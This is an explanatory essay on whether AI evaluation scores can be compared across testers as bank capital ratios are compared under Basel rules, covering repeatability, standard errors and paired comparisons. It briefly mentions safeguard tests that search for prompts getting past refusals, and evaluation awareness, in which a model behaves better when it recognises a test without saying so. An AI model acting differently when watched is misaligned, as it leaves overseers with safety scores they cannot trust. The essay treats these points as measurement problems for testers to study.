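# Reproducibility of AI evaluation scores as a basis for regulatory comparison

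## What a capital ratio and an AI evaluation score are

Bank supervisors compare banks by a single figure, the capital ratio, which measures the losses a bank can bear relative to the riskiness of its assets. AI developers and governments now produce scores by giving AI models tasks and grading the answers. A score may measure how many science questions a model answers correctly, or how often it refuses a dangerous request. Laws have begun to refer to these scores, so it matters whether an authority can learn something about the models by comparing one developer's score with another's, or with a foreign government's. The capital ratio is a useful reference point for that question because regulators already compare it across countries.

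### The capital ratio

Capital is, roughly, what would be left for a bank's owners if the bank sold its assets and paid its debts. Losses eat into capital before they reach depositors. How much of it a bank needs depends on what the bank holds, since a loan to a small company goes bad more often than a government bond. Regulators therefore multiply each asset by a weight for its risk and add up the results. The sum is the bank's risk-weighted assets, and

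capital ratio = capital ÷ risk-weighted assets.

The weights come from the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, the body in which central banks and supervisors agree on common rules. The Basel Committee's *Standardised approach* gives the bonds of a government with the top credit rating a weight of 0%. An ordinary home loan worth between 60% and 80% of the property carries 30%, and a loan to a larger company without a credit rating carries 100%. A very simple bank might look like this:

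| Asset | Amount (€ million) | Risk weight | Risk-weighted amount (€ million) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top-rated government bonds | 50 | 0% | 0 |
| Home loans at 70% of property value | 100 | 30% | 30 |
| Loans to unrated companies | 70 | 100% | 70 |
| Total | 220 | | 100 |

If this bank has capital of 10, its ratio is 10 ÷ 100, or 10%. Suppose it now sells the bonds and lends the 50 to unrated companies. It has the same capital and the same total assets, but its risk-weighted assets rise to 150 and its ratio falls to 6.7%. (Real banks also add amounts for trading losses and for operational failures such as fraud.)

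The Basel Committee's *Calculation of minimum risk-based capital requirements* requires banks to hold total capital of at least 8% of risk-weighted assets at all times. The best-quality capital, chiefly ordinary shares and retained profits, must be at least 4.5% of risk-weighted assets. The bank above meets the 8% minimum with a ratio of 10% and fails it with 6.7%. Buffers come on top of the minimum, including one of 2.5% for every bank. According to *On the comparison of capital requirements for global systemically important banks* (Baudino, Beissinger and colleagues, 2026), a bank that draws on its buffers faces limits on paying out profits, and authorities treat a bank below the minimum as no longer viable.

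Countries then adopt the definition in national law. The US federal regulations (eCFR) define the ratio for institutions under the Federal Reserve as the same kind of capital divided by the same kind of denominator. So 10% in Paris and 10% in New York are at least results of the same calculation, and both authorities can compare them with the common minimum. Baudino and colleagues add a political reason for that minimum, which is that it stops countries from undercutting one another to favour their own banks.

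Banks compute their own capital ratios, which would be worth little if nobody checked them. Under the Basel Committee's *Four key principles*, supervisors review each bank's compliance through some combination of on-site inspections, regular reports, talks with management and the work of external auditors. They can restrict dividends or require a bank to raise capital immediately. The Committee's *Definitions and applications* also requires banks to publish key figures, many of them in templates whose rows and columns they may not renumber. A senior officer must attest in writing that the bank followed its own internal controls in preparing these figures.

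Countries also check each other. The Basel Committee's *RCAP* describes a programme, begun in 2012, in which assessors compare national rules with the agreed minimum and examine whether banks calculate their ratios consistently across borders. The Committee's *RCAP Jurisdictional assessments* reports that the 28 member jurisdictions account for 90% of the world's banking assets.

### From a task to a score

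An evaluation is a set of tasks that a tester gives to an AI model under a stated procedure, with a rule for scoring the answers. A benchmark is a fixed, named evaluation that many parties run. Some testers use "evaluation" only for the whole testing exercise. The fullest official account of the steps in an evaluation is *Best Practice* (July 2026), from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The Network, called the International Network of AI Safety Institutes until December 2025, links government testing bodies from nine countries and the European Union.

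Suppose a tester wants to know how well a model handles graduate-level science. The ability the tester hopes to measure is called the construct, and nobody can observe it directly. As a stand-in, the tester picks GPQA Diamond, a benchmark of 198 multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry. The tester still has to make most of the decisions that shape the score.

One choice is exactly which model to test. Developers update models under the same product name, and the company that hosts a model may run it with reduced numerical precision or a lower limit on how much text it can process at once. The Network warns that the same model can have materially different capabilities on two hosts, so the tester should record the host as well as the version. The tester also decides whether to leave on the developer's safeguards, the technical measures that block harmful answers.

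The next part of the setup is the prompt, the text that gives the model the question, including its wording, its layout and the required answer format. For a multiple-choice question, the prompt may be nearly the whole setup. A benchmark such as SWE-bench Verified, where the model has to fix bugs in real software, also needs a scaffold. The scaffold (or harness) is software that gives the model tools, manages its memory and runs it in a loop, so that it can read files, try a fix, see the result and try again.

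The tester then sets the inference budget, which covers the tokens (the fragments of text that a model reads and writes), reasoning effort, attempts and time that the model may use on each task. More reasoning effort generally raises scores and costs more. The tester also sets the temperature, which controls how much chance affects the choice of each word.

Many testers adjust these settings over several rounds to find out what the model can do. This process is called elicitation, and it can include further training of the model. A tester who tunes the prompt on the same questions used for the final score will overstate the model's ability. The Network therefore advises testers to tune on one part of the questions, typically 70–80% when the set is small, and to report the score on the rest.

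The model then answers the questions, and a grader marks the answers. For GPQA Diamond, the grader can be a short program that compares the letter the model chose with the correct one. Essays and plans need a person or, increasingly, a second language model that follows a written marking scheme. The Network wants testers to compare the second model's grades with human judgements on a sample before they rely on it.

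The last step, aggregation, turns many verdicts into one number, and different methods can produce different scores from the same answers. Suppose a model attempts each of ten questions four times. It gets six questions right every time, two right only once, and the other two wrong every time. The average over all forty attempts is 65%. If one success is enough to count a question as solved, the score is 80%. If more than half the attempts must succeed, it is 60%. The right figure depends on whether the tester cares about typical performance, what the model can manage at least once, or reliability.

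A reader who sees only a score of 80% can't tell how the evaluation was run. David Manheim's *Evaluating AI is Hard; Not Evaluating AI is Stupid* points out that two runs of the same evaluation may differ in framework, model version, prompt or temperature. It adds that a score of 90% has no clear meaning by itself, since it may be excellent or merely good. On paper, a capital ratio of 10% does have a meaning by itself, which is that the bank can lose 10 for every 100 of risk-weighted assets before its capital is gone.

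### Who runs evaluations

Developers run most AI evaluations. They use some benchmarks to steer training and others to advertise or document the finished model. Firms that want to deploy a model also run evaluations to check whether it suits their purpose.

AI safety institutes are government bodies that test advanced models, whatever their current official names. The American institute is part of NIST, the US standards agency. It was called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) until autumn 2026 and is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). It has tested frontier models in partnership with leading US developers. NIST has used results from 22 frontier models on GPQA Diamond and two other benchmarks to work out how to state the uncertainty of a score. Outside evaluators, such as the non-profit METR, are the remaining group. They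 often have less money and computing power than the developers whose models they test.

These parties have no long-established shared method. In January 2026, NIST wrote in *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* that consistent practices for valid, transparent and reproducible evaluations were "only beginning to emerge", and offered its own draft guidance for voluntary use.

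### Capability scores and safety scores

GPQA Diamond yields a capability score, which measures what a model can do. Other evaluations measure what a model will do, or what others can make it do. The simplest safety score is the refusal rate, the share of harmful requests that the model declines. In safeguard tests, testers look for prompts that get past the refusals. Propensity evaluations estimate how likely a model is to behave in a certain way, such as deceiving its user, when nothing forces it to.

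The two kinds are easy to confuse because the same event can raise one score and lower the other. If a model declines to answer a question about a toxic chemical, its refusal rate goes up. In a test of chemical knowledge, the same refusal counts as a wrong answer, so the score understates what the model knows. Averages also mean different things. Answering 99% of science questions correctly shows very good knowledge of science, but a model that refuses 99% of requests for help with a weapon still helps with one in a hundred, and an attacker may be free to ask again.

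Evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested, is a further difficulty for safety scores. A model that recognises a test may behave better in it than in ordinary use. The Network adds that a model may be aware of the test without mentioning it in its output.

### Repeatability, reproducibility, comparability, validity

In measurement science, repeatability is how closely successive measurements of the same thing agree when they are made under the same conditions, which include the procedure, observer, instrument and place, within a short time (NIST, 1994). Reproducibility is how closely measurements of the same thing agree when the conditions change, and a claim of reproducibility must specify which conditions changed.

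In AI evaluation, repeatability is how closely scores agree when the same team repeats a test with the same setup. Reproducibility is how closely they agree when a different team tests the same model with its own setup. Computer scientists do not always use "reproducibility" this way. The computing society ACM calls a result "reproduced" when a different team obtains it with the original setup, and "replicated" when that team builds its own (*New Changes to Badging Terminology*, 2020). Until 2020, ACM used the two words the other way round.

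Two models' scores are comparable if a difference between the scores reflects a difference between the models and not between the tests. Construct validity is whether a test measures the ability or risk it is supposed to measure.

A bathroom scale that always reads 5 kg too high shows the difference between repeatability, reproducibility and accuracy. Anna weighs 70 kg. She steps on the scale three times and it reads 75 kg each time, so its repeatability is perfect but its reading is wrong. A friend's accurate scale reads 70 kg. Reproducibility is poor because the two scales disagree by 5 kg, even though each gives consistent readings. If the friend had owned the same faulty model, the readings would have agreed and both would have been wrong.

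Suppose Ben weighs 72 kg and Anna weighs 70 kg. If both use a faulty scale that adds 5 kg, it shows 77 and 75 kg, so they can still tell that Ben is 2 kg heavier. If Anna uses the faulty scale and Ben uses an accurate one, the readings are 75 and 72 kg, and Anna wrongly appears heavier. Even an accurate reading may not be a valid measure of what someone wants to know. A doctor who uses Ben's weight to judge his body fat may be misled, because weight also includes muscle.

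Testers cannot check a score for "mathematical reasoning" against a known true value, as the owner of a faulty scale can by putting a standard weight on it. The owner can then subtract the error from every later reading. Testers can compare a score with other scores, or with how people do on the same questions, but neither comparison tells them how far the score is from the true value.

Testers who compare models must also choose what to hold constant. The Network holds that they should always grade the answers by the same criteria, but it is less strict about how the answers are produced. Identical prompts are right for testing how a given prompt works on different models. If a prompt suits one model and confuses another, however, the second model's score is weak evidence of what it could do. A tester who wants to find each model's best performance may therefore have to test the models differently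 to compare them fairly.

### The argument

The case for reading evaluation scores as supervisors read capital ratios rests on five premises.

1. The same team, repeating a test with the same setup, gets the same score.
2. A different team, testing the same model with its own setup, gets that score too.
3. Testers try equally hard to bring out what each model can do.
4. Models with equal scores pose equal risk.
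5. Someone fixes the procedure and checks that testers followed it.

If all five hold, authorities can compare scores from different developers and countries as they compare capital ratios.

Without premise 1, a gap between two models' scores may be due to chance, and without premise 2 it may come from the testers. Premise 3 is separate from premise 2 because a score can be reproducible and still not support a fair comparison. Two teams might agree closely about model A while a third puts ten times as much effort into testing model B. The score for A is then reproducible, but comparing A with B is still unfair. The simple bank above doesn't have this problem, since putting more effort into adding up its assets does not change the total.

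Premise 4 is about validity and could fail even if all testers agreed on every score. Its banking counterpart is that the weights already account for risk, so a 10% ratio means an equally thick cushion at a mortgage bank and at a business lender. Premise 5 is the one banking most visibly satisfies, through the Basel rules and the supervisors who enforce them. It also supports premises 2 and 3, because testers who follow one procedure under inspection have less room to differ in setup or effort.

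"The same" and "equal" must allow for some variation. A two-point spread between repeated runs does not matter if the models are thirty points apart, but it ruins the comparison if they are one point apart or if a legal threshold falls within that spread. The conclusion requires only the consistency that banks achieve, which is less than the formula suggests. Baudino and colleagues caution that differences in how banks and countries compute risk weights can distort the comparison of capital requirements.

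## How comparable bank capital ratios are in practice

The simple bank took its risk weights from a fixed table, so anyone who calculates its risk-weighted assets gets the same total. For most of their loans, many large banks instead use internal models, with their supervisor's approval. These are statistical models that estimate risk largely from a bank's own lending records. Two banks with identical loans can therefore report different risk-weighted assets and different capital ratios. Supervisors have spent more than a decade measuring these differences and trying to reduce them.

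### How a bank's model produces a risk weight

An internal model for loans produces up to three estimates. The probability of default (PD) is the chance that a borrower will stop paying within a year. The loss given default (LGD) is the share of the debt that the bank would not recover after a default. The exposure at default is the amount the borrower would owe at default, which can be well above today's balance if the borrower has an unused credit line.

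The Basel rules fix the same formula for every bank, but the result depends heavily on the bank's own estimates. For a corporate loan with two and a half years to run, a probability of default (PD) of 1% and a loss given default (LGD) of 45% produce a risk weight of about 92%. A bank that estimates the PD at 0.5% with the same LGD gets about 70%. A bank that keeps the PD at 1% but estimates the LGD at 22.5% gets about 46%, because the weight is proportional to the LGD. On a loan of €100 million, risk-weighted assets therefore range from about €46 million to €92 million across these estimates. The bank has a reason to prefer the low end, because it then needs less capital.

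Banks using the "foundation" version of the approach estimate only the PD and take the other inputs from the regulator, while banks using the "advanced" version estimate all three inputs. Baudino and colleagues found that foundation models lead to higher risk-weighted assets.

### Thirty-two banks rate the same borrowers

A bank with safe customers should have low average risk weights, so a gap between two banks' averages does not prove that their models disagree. The Basel Committee's *Regulatory consistency of risk-weighted assets in the banking book* (2013) drew on data from more than 100 major banks and attributed most of the variation in average weights to differences in what the banks held. To isolate the remaining variation, the Committee asked 32 large international banks to assess the same governments, banks and companies, much as several institutes might test one AI model. According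 to *Background and overview of proposals* (2022), a British consultation text, using this common set largely removed differences in actual risk. The variation that remained reflected the banks' models and their supervisors' practices.

The banks agreed closely on which borrowers were riskier than others, but not on how risky each borrower was. Suppose one bank gives three companies probabilities of default of 0.1%, 0.2% and 0.4%, and another gives them 0.2%, 0.4% and 0.8%. The ranking is identical, but every figure at the second bank is twice as high. Agreement on rank helps someone choosing between borrowers, but it does little to make capital ratios comparable, because they depend on the levels.

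The Basel Committee found that disagreement between banks' models could move the reported ratios of some outlier banks by as much as 2 percentage points in either direction from a 10% benchmark. Most banks fell within a narrower range. At the benchmark, a bank with capital of 10 has risk-weighted assets of 100. If its models are among the harshest, the same assets count as 125 and the ratio is 10 ÷ 125, or 8%. If its models are among the most lenient, they count as 83.3 and the ratio is 12%. A bank at 8% just meets the Basel minimum and has nothing left for its buffers, while a bank at 12% also covers the standard 2.5% buffer.

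Premise 2 of the argument, read strictly, therefore fails for banks too, because a different team assessing the same thing with its own approved model does not get the same number. A supervisor can still tell a bank at 16% from one at 9%, but a one-point difference between two banks that use different models is much weaker evidence of a real difference.

Banks agreed most closely on companies and least on governments. The Committee thinks one likely reason for the differences is that the borrowers in the exercise seldom default, which leaves banks with little data. Suppose a bank has lent to 200 very safe companies for five years without a single default. If the true PD is 0.05% a year and defaults are independent, the chance of seeing no defaults is about 61%. If the true PD is 0.2%, four times as high, the chance is still about 13%. The bank's own history can't show which figure is right,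 so two careful analysts may choose differently. LGD is even harder to estimate, because a bank learns what it can recover only after a default. There are few government borrowers and very few government defaults to learn from.

The exercise compared banks with each other, so it could not show which of them was right. The Basel Committee's *Second report on risk-weighted assets in the banking book* (2016) came closer to showing this by comparing estimates with later outcomes. It covered loans to households and small businesses, where defaults are more common, at 35 banks. Averaged across the banks, estimated PDs matched actual default rates reasonably well. Estimates of LGD tracked losses less well, and the gaps were much larger at individual banks. Local conditions explain part of that, since retail lending is mostly local. Data from 37 banks on exposure at default were more worrying, because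 some estimates had no empirical support and some banks had used data about one type of asset to justify estimates for an unrelated type.

### Trading portfolios

Banks also use models for the securities and derivatives they hold to trade. For the Basel Committee's *Regulatory Consistency Assessment Programme (RCAP)* (2013), 17 banks in nine jurisdictions calculated the risk of the same hypothetical portfolios. On the two most diversified portfolios, which most resemble a real bank's holdings, the standard deviation of the resulting capital requirements was 24% to 30% of the mean. Results sometimes varied more for individual positions, and they tended to vary more for complex products than for simple ones.

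The Committee also tested how much of the disagreement came from a few technical settings. It recalculated each bank's value-at-risk, a loss that the bank should exceed only rarely, for instance 1% of the time. For every bank, it used the same length of data period, the same method of scaling losses to a longer horizon and the same method of estimating the 1% point from the data. This reduced the variation by about one third. The rest came from the histories of gains and losses that the banks had calculated for the same portfolios, so standardizing the settings alone would have left most of the variation in place.

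The Basel Committee considers some diversity in banks' risk models desirable, because the financial system could be less stable if all banks measured risk in the same way. It did not try to determine how much variation would be acceptable.

### Floors, a cruder ratio and repeated tests

By December 2017 the Basel Committee was describing a "worrying degree of variability" in risk weights at the peak of the financial crisis. *Background and overview of proposals* adds that investors had lost confidence in banks' capital ratios. Baudino and colleagues report that, under the reforms the Committee completed in 2017, banks may no longer use the advanced approach for large companies or other banks, where defaults are rare. They may not use internal models at all for the credit risk of shares or for operational risk.

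The broadest of these reforms is the output floor. A bank that uses its own models must also calculate its risk-weighted assets with the standard weights, and its total may not fall below 72.5% of the standard total. Suppose a bank with capital of 10 has risk-weighted assets of 100 by its own models and 150 by the standard weights. The floor is 72.5% of 150, or 108.75, so its capital ratio drops from 10% to 9.2%. If its models had produced 120, the floor would not have changed its ratio. The rule therefore adjusts only the most lenient results, and the other differences between banks remain.

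A floor works only if banks calculate it on a consistent basis. In the trading exercise, the Basel Committee looked at an older floor for one class of complex products. Banks calculated this floor partly with their own models, and it varied more from bank to bank than any other measure for those products. The output floor avoids this weakness because it uses the standard weights.

The agreed starting date for the final reforms was January 2023, with a phase-in of five years for some parts. According to the Basel Committee's *RCAP on timeliness* (2025), the output floor was in effect in around 80% of 27 member jurisdictions at the end of September 2025. Its level still differs among the homes of the largest banks, as the timetables that Baudino and colleagues collected show:

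| Jurisdiction | Start | Path |
|---|---|---|
| China | 72.5% in January 2024 | Complete |
| Canada | 65% in April 2023 | Paused at 67.5%, with at least two years' notice before any rise |
| Switzerland | 60% in March 2025 | 72.5% by 2028 |
| Japan | 50% in March 2024, a year earlier for some banks | Up 5 points a year, to 72.5% by March 2029 |
| European banking union | 50% in January 2025 | 72.5% by 2030, with some relief until the end of 2032 |
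| United Kingdom | January 2027 | 72.5% by 2030 |
| United States | No output floor planned | Standard weights to replace most models |

The United States already limits models in another way, by requiring its largest banks to calculate their capital ratios with both models and standard weights and to meet the requirements under each. For most of these banks, the standard weights impose the stricter requirement. A March 2026 proposal would end the use of models for credit and operational risk but keep them for trading risk. On December 1, Schroeder (2026, *Bowman*) reported that Michelle Bowman, the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, expected a final vote by the end of the year.

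A second remedy leaves out risk weights. The leverage ratio divides a bank's better-quality capital by its total exposures, and the Basel minimum is 3%. The simple bank had capital of 10 and assets of 220, so its leverage ratio was about 4.5%. Its switch from government bonds to company loans, which cut its capital ratio, would have left the leverage ratio unchanged. A bank can't improve its leverage ratio by changing its risk model, but the ratio also doesn't show when the bank's assets have become riskier, so regulators use it as a backstop.

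Even this cruder ratio varies between countries. Baudino and colleagues note that Britain and Japan exclude central bank claims from total exposures and compensate with minimums of 3.25% and 3.15%. China requires 4%. At the end of 2025, average requirements for the largest banks, including buffers, ranged from 3.5% in Canada to 5% in Switzerland and the United States, although the American rules changed in April 2026. Accounting rules also differ in how far they let banks offset what they owe on derivatives against what others owe them.

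The Committee has also repeated its tests. The Basel Committee (2013) ran an earlier trading exercise with 15 banks, using several of the same portfolios as the later one. Between the two rounds, results moved closer together for a fairly new type of model that covers defaults and downgrades, perhaps because industry practice had matured. Results for shares and commodities moved further apart, possibly because markets had become more volatile. Each round let supervisors and banks identify the outliers, and supervisors and banks had begun to act on the results of the lending exercise by the time the Committee published them.

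### The largest banks in 2026

Capital requirements still differ between jurisdictions, according to a July 2026 study by Baudino and colleagues at the Bank for International Settlements. The study covers 29 banks in seven jurisdictions with around 70% of the world's banking assets. All seven apply the 8% minimum but combine it with different buffers and supervisory add-ons, so a bank's total requirement has between four and eight components. The average total requirement, including guidance that is not strictly binding, ranges from almost 12% to almost 17% of risk-weighted assets. For the best-quality capital alone, binding requirements range from about 8% to 11%.

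These percentages apply to denominators that are themselves hard to compare. Risk-weighted assets amount to around 30% of total assets at the large banks of Canada, Japan, Switzerland, Britain and the banking union. The figure is 45% in the United States and 55% in China. Multiplying the required ratio by this share gives a rough idea of the capital required for each 100 of total assets:

| Jurisdiction | Binding capital requirement (% of risk-weighted assets) | Risk-weighted assets (% of total assets) | Capital required per 100 of total assets |
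|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | 16.24 | 26.21 | 4.3 |
| Switzerland | 14.99 | 30.51 | 4.6 |
| European banking union | 14.69 | 28.01 | 4.1 |
| United States | 14.04 | 44.93 | 6.3 |
| China | 11.95 | 54.85 | 6.6 |
| Japan | 11.85 | 27.86 | 3.3 |
| Canada | 11.56 | 30.90 | 3.6 |

British banks face the highest required ratio, yet they need about a third less capital per unit of assets than American banks. Chinese banks' required ratio is among the lowest, but they need the most capital per unit of assets. Chinese and American banks may hold riskier assets, so these differences don't prove that British rules are lax.

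Baudino and colleagues could only partly separate the two explanations. When American banks apply their own models to their loans, the results are broadly in line with those of European and Canadian banks, so much of the American figure must come from the rule that makes them use standard weights. The study also recalculated the figures of banks in the banking union, Canada, Switzerland and Japan as if the American limit on models applied to them. Their median ratio of risk-weighted assets to total assets rose from 28% to 36%, which closes about half of the gap to the American median of 45%. Much of the remaining gap seems to reflect differences in business, since American banks tend to hold fewer home loans. The 72.5% output floor, fully applied, would raise the other banks' median only to 32%.

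Regulators may be compensating for lenient measurement by requiring higher ratios. Across the 29 banks, each additional point of required capital is associated with a 3.7-point lower share of risk-weighted assets, but this relationship accounts for only about a fifth of the variation.

The ratios that banks report are closer together than the requirements, with total capital averaging 18%. Banks watch their competitors' ratios and aim for similar ones, and some supervisors encourage this. Reported ratios can therefore move closer together even when the models behind them give different results, so their similarity is not good evidence of consistent measurement.

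The researchers had to collect the figures for the comparison by hand from annual reports and regulatory disclosures. Despite the Committee's templates, the reports as a whole have no common structure and generally aren't machine-readable. Some figures are not public for individual banks, and the study had to use averages or estimates for part of the British and European guidance.

### What makes the comparison workable

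Most of the difficulty in comparing bank capital ratios comes from the denominator, risk-weighted assets. The numerator, capital, starts from a bank's audited accounts, and the law defines which items count. Countries still treat a few of these items differently, such as the value of software, but Baudino and colleagues considered these differences too small compared with those in risk-weighted assets to analyse further.

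Supervisors can also examine that source. A bank needs their approval before it uses a model to calculate its capital requirement, and they see data that the public does not. During the second trading exercise, an international team visited six of the 17 banks, asked each detailed questions about its model and cleared up doubts about the data. Without this access, the Committee would have known that the results differed but would have found it much harder to learn why.

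New disclosure rules that accompany the output floor require banks to publish their risk-weighted assets as calculated by their models next to the figure under the standard weights. Outsiders have therefore recently also gained a limited ability to compare banks from different countries on a similar basis, which is how the BIS researchers obtained their adjusted figures. At the end of 2025 the data were available for the largest banks in the banking union, Canada, Switzerland and Japan, but not yet for those in Britain or China.

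## Repeatability: how much a score varies when the same team repeats the test

An AI model that takes the same test twice usually gets two different scores, whereas a bank's risk model gives the same capital ratio each time it is run on the same loans. The difference between scores can be extreme on single tasks. A Qwen model scored 0.80 in one run and 0.10 in another on an expense reimbursement task in *SaaS-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of office work in commercial web software. A Gemini model scored 0.10 twice and then 0.70.

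Such differences only partly cancel out over a whole benchmark. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) ran the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified ten times for each of twelve combinations of model, scaffold and temperature. Even with an identical setup, the best and worst of the ten scores for each combination differed by 2.2 to 6.0 points. Premise 1 is therefore false if read strictly. Whether it holds well enough for comparisons depends on how large the variation is and how far testers can reduce it.

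Scores vary between repeats partly because the model picks its words with some randomness, and partly because of the computers that run the model and the test. The choice of questions does not affect repeatability, because a team that repeats the test uses the same ones. But a different set of 198 science questions of the same kind would have produced a somewhat different score, which matters to anyone who reads the score as a measure of how much science the model knows.

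### The standard error of a score

Suppose a model answers 77% of GPQA Diamond's 198 questions correctly. The standard error indicates how far such a score typically lies from the one that an endless supply of similar questions would give. For a share p of correct answers to n independent questions,

standard error = √(p(1 − p) / n).

For a score of 77% on 198 questions, the standard error is √(0.77 × 0.23 / 198), or about 3 percentage points. The usual 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors, or about 6 points, either way, from 71% to 83%. If testers repeated the test with many fresh sets of questions, about 95% of the resulting intervals would contain the true value.

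The formula combines random variation from the choice of questions with random variation in the model's answers. For example, a consistent model that always gets the same 77% of questions right has a standard error of 3 points, and so does an erratic model that has a 77% chance of getting each question right. When the team repeats the test, the consistent model's score stays the same, while the erratic model's score typically moves by 3 points. Averaging ten runs would reduce the erratic model's standard error to about 1 point but leave the consistent model's unchanged.

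With real models, both differences between runs and the selection of tasks contribute to the variance. In one combination that Bjarnason and colleagues tested, the coding model DeepSWE-preview solved 34.4% of the 500 tasks on average. The formula gives a standard error of 2.1 points for a single run, while the scores from the ten runs had a standard deviation of 1.5 points. Variances (the squares of these figures) add up, so differences between runs account for about half of the total variance and the selection of tasks for the other half.

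The standard error formula is unreliable for scores near 0% or 100%, which matters for safety scores. If a model refuses all 300 harmful requests in a test, the formula gives a standard error of zero. But a model that complies with 1% of such requests would still refuse all 300 in about one test in twenty.

### Comparing two models

A comparison needs more questions than a single score does, because both scores contain error. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, adapts a standard formula from other experimental sciences. For two models A and B with one run each, and without matching their answers question by question, it comes to

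n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (p_A(1 − p_A) + p_B(1 − p_B)) / gap².

The 1.96 keeps the rate of false alarms at 5%. The 0.84 gives the test 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting a real gap. Detecting a gap of 2 points between models that score around 77% requires 7.84 × 0.354 / 0.0004, or roughly 7,000 questions, which is 35 times as many as GPQA Diamond has. With GPQA Diamond's 198 questions, the smallest gap that testers can detect this reliably is about 12 points.

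Testers can lower this requirement by giving both models the same questions and comparing the answers one by one, because models tend to get the same questions wrong. Suppose that out of 1,000 questions, model A gets 770 right and model B gets 790. The informative questions are those that only one model gets right. If there are 300 of these, B gets 160 right and A gets 140, and coin tosses would produce a split at least that uneven more than a quarter of the time. If there are only 60, B gets 40 right and A gets 20, and coin tosses would produce a split that uneven only slightly more than 1% of the time. The gap is 2 percentage points in both cases, but only the second is good evidence that B is better.

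Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, compared more than 100,000 pairs of models and found that, as a rule of thumb for many benchmarks, pairing roughly halves the variance of the gap. This reduces the 7,000 questions to about 3,500. Averaging over several runs also helps, and the two methods work best together. On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, two models that score around 50% need a gap of 11 points for statistical significance at the 5% level. Pairing alone or averaging alone lowers that to 8 points, and Wang finds that using both lowers it to between 2 and 4 points for typical pairs.

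Pairing, however, requires the results for each question. An authority that has only the published averages from two developers must use the weaker, unpaired comparison, even if both developers ran the same test.

All these calculations assume that the questions are independent. Many benchmarks contain clusters of related questions, such as several about one passage of text, and ignoring the clusters can make a score look much more precise than it is. MGSM's 2,500 school mathematics questions are 250 problems, each in ten languages, and a model that can't solve a problem in French will probably fail it in German too. Miller calculated standard errors for Anthropic's models with and without an adjustment for clusters. On MGSM the adjustment raised the standard error from 0.86 to 1.62 points, so the 2,500 questions gave about as much information as 700 independent ones. The adjustment tripled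 the standard error on DROP, which has 9,622 questions about 588 passages, but raised it by only a tenth on RACE-H, another reading test.

### Accuracy on the test and accuracy beyond it

The purpose of a score determines whether the selection of questions counts as error. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), published by NIST as report AI 800-3, defines two quantities that a single percentage can represent. Benchmark accuracy is performance on exactly the questions in the test, while generalized accuracy is performance on all potential questions of the same kind.

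Benchmark accuracy is the right measure when the listed questions are what matters, as in a driving theory test with a published question list. Benchmark accuracy is uncertain only because the model's answers vary between runs, so the simple formula, which also accounts for the selection of questions, gives intervals that are too wide. The simple intervals are valid for generalized accuracy, but testers can narrow them by running each question more times. According to NIST's *New Report*, a summary of the work, two models can differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy. A regulator could then correctly say that model A did better on GPQA Diamond, but not that A is better at graduate-level science.

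Keller and colleagues also tried the generalized linear mixed model, a method that is common in other fields but rare in AI testing. It assumes that the chance of a correct answer depends on the AI model's ability and the question's difficulty, and it estimates both from all the answers together. They applied it to 22 frontier models on GPQA Diamond, BIG-Bench Hard (a collection of reasoning tasks) and Global-MMLU Lite (a multilingual test of knowledge). The accuracy estimates were similar to plain averages, but the intervals for generalized accuracy were narrower. The narrower intervals depend on extra assumptions about the data, and testers can check only some of them.

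The mixed models also separated variation between questions from inconsistency on the same question. The tested models averaged about 83% on two BIG-Bench Hard tasks, one with word problems about small tables and one about whether an argument is logically valid. They answered each table question more consistently than each logic question, but the table questions varied more in difficulty, with some much harder than others. A tester with money for more work should therefore repeat the logic questions and write more table questions.

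On GPQA Diamond, chemistry questions were the hardest for the 22 models. The question writers' difficulty labels bore little relation to how hard the questions were for the models. NIST suggests that different questions may be hard for people and for AI models, or that the labels may be wrong even for people.

### How much repeated runs help

Repetition reduces only the part of the error that comes from variation in the model's answers to the same question. Miller gives the example of a test where the chance of a correct answer is spread evenly from 0% to 100% across the questions. Running the test twice instead of once cuts the total variance by a third, and running it four times cuts it by half. No number of runs can cut it by more than two thirds, because the remaining third comes from the selection of questions.

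In a related example with 198 questions and a paired comparison, Miller finds that ten runs instead of one lower the smallest reliably detectable gap between two models' scores from 13.2 to 7.5 points. An arithmetic slip makes both figures slightly too high. The example reduces the variance that comes from the questions by a third, but with the stated correlation of 0.5 between the two models, pairing halves it. The corrected gaps are about 12.9 and 6.8 points.

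GPQA Diamond has 198 questions, so sixteen runs produce 3,168 answers. Using 3,168 in the simple formula would give a standard error of 0.7 points, which is far too small for generalized accuracy because the sixteen answers to each question form a cluster. The tester should average the answers to each question and calculate the standard error across the 198 averages. The research group Epoch AI runs most models sixteen times on this benchmark. Its charts show one standard error either way, a range that contains the true value only about two thirds of the time. A reader who takes it for a 95% interval will see real differences where there may be none.

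For SWE-bench Verified, Bjarnason and colleagues worked out how many runs of each model a comparison needs, at 80% power and with the typical standard deviation of 1.5 points:

| Gap to detect | Runs of each model |
|---|---|
| 10 points | 1 |
| 5 points | 2 |
| 2 points | 9 |
| 1 point | 36 |

These numbers apply to differences in benchmark accuracy on the same 500 tasks. They are also a reason not to announce an improvement of 2 or 3 points after a single run, as is common, because the improvement may be due to chance.

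### Why answers vary at temperature zero

A model often gives different answers to the same question even with the temperature set to zero, so this setting doesn't remove the need for repeated runs. In theory the answers should be identical, because at zero the model always chooses the most likely next token.

This happens because computers store numbers with a limited number of digits, and rounding makes the result of a sum depend on the order of the additions. With three significant digits, 1,000 + 4 rounds back to 1,000, and adding another 4 twice changes nothing. If the computer adds the three fours first, it gets 12, and the total rounds to 1,010. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) traces the problem to servers that process many users' requests in one batch and divide up the sums differently depending on the size of the batch. The answer to one user's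 question can therefore depend on how busy the server is. The numerical differences are tiny, but they can change which of two almost equally likely tokens ranks first, and everything the model writes afterwards builds on that token.

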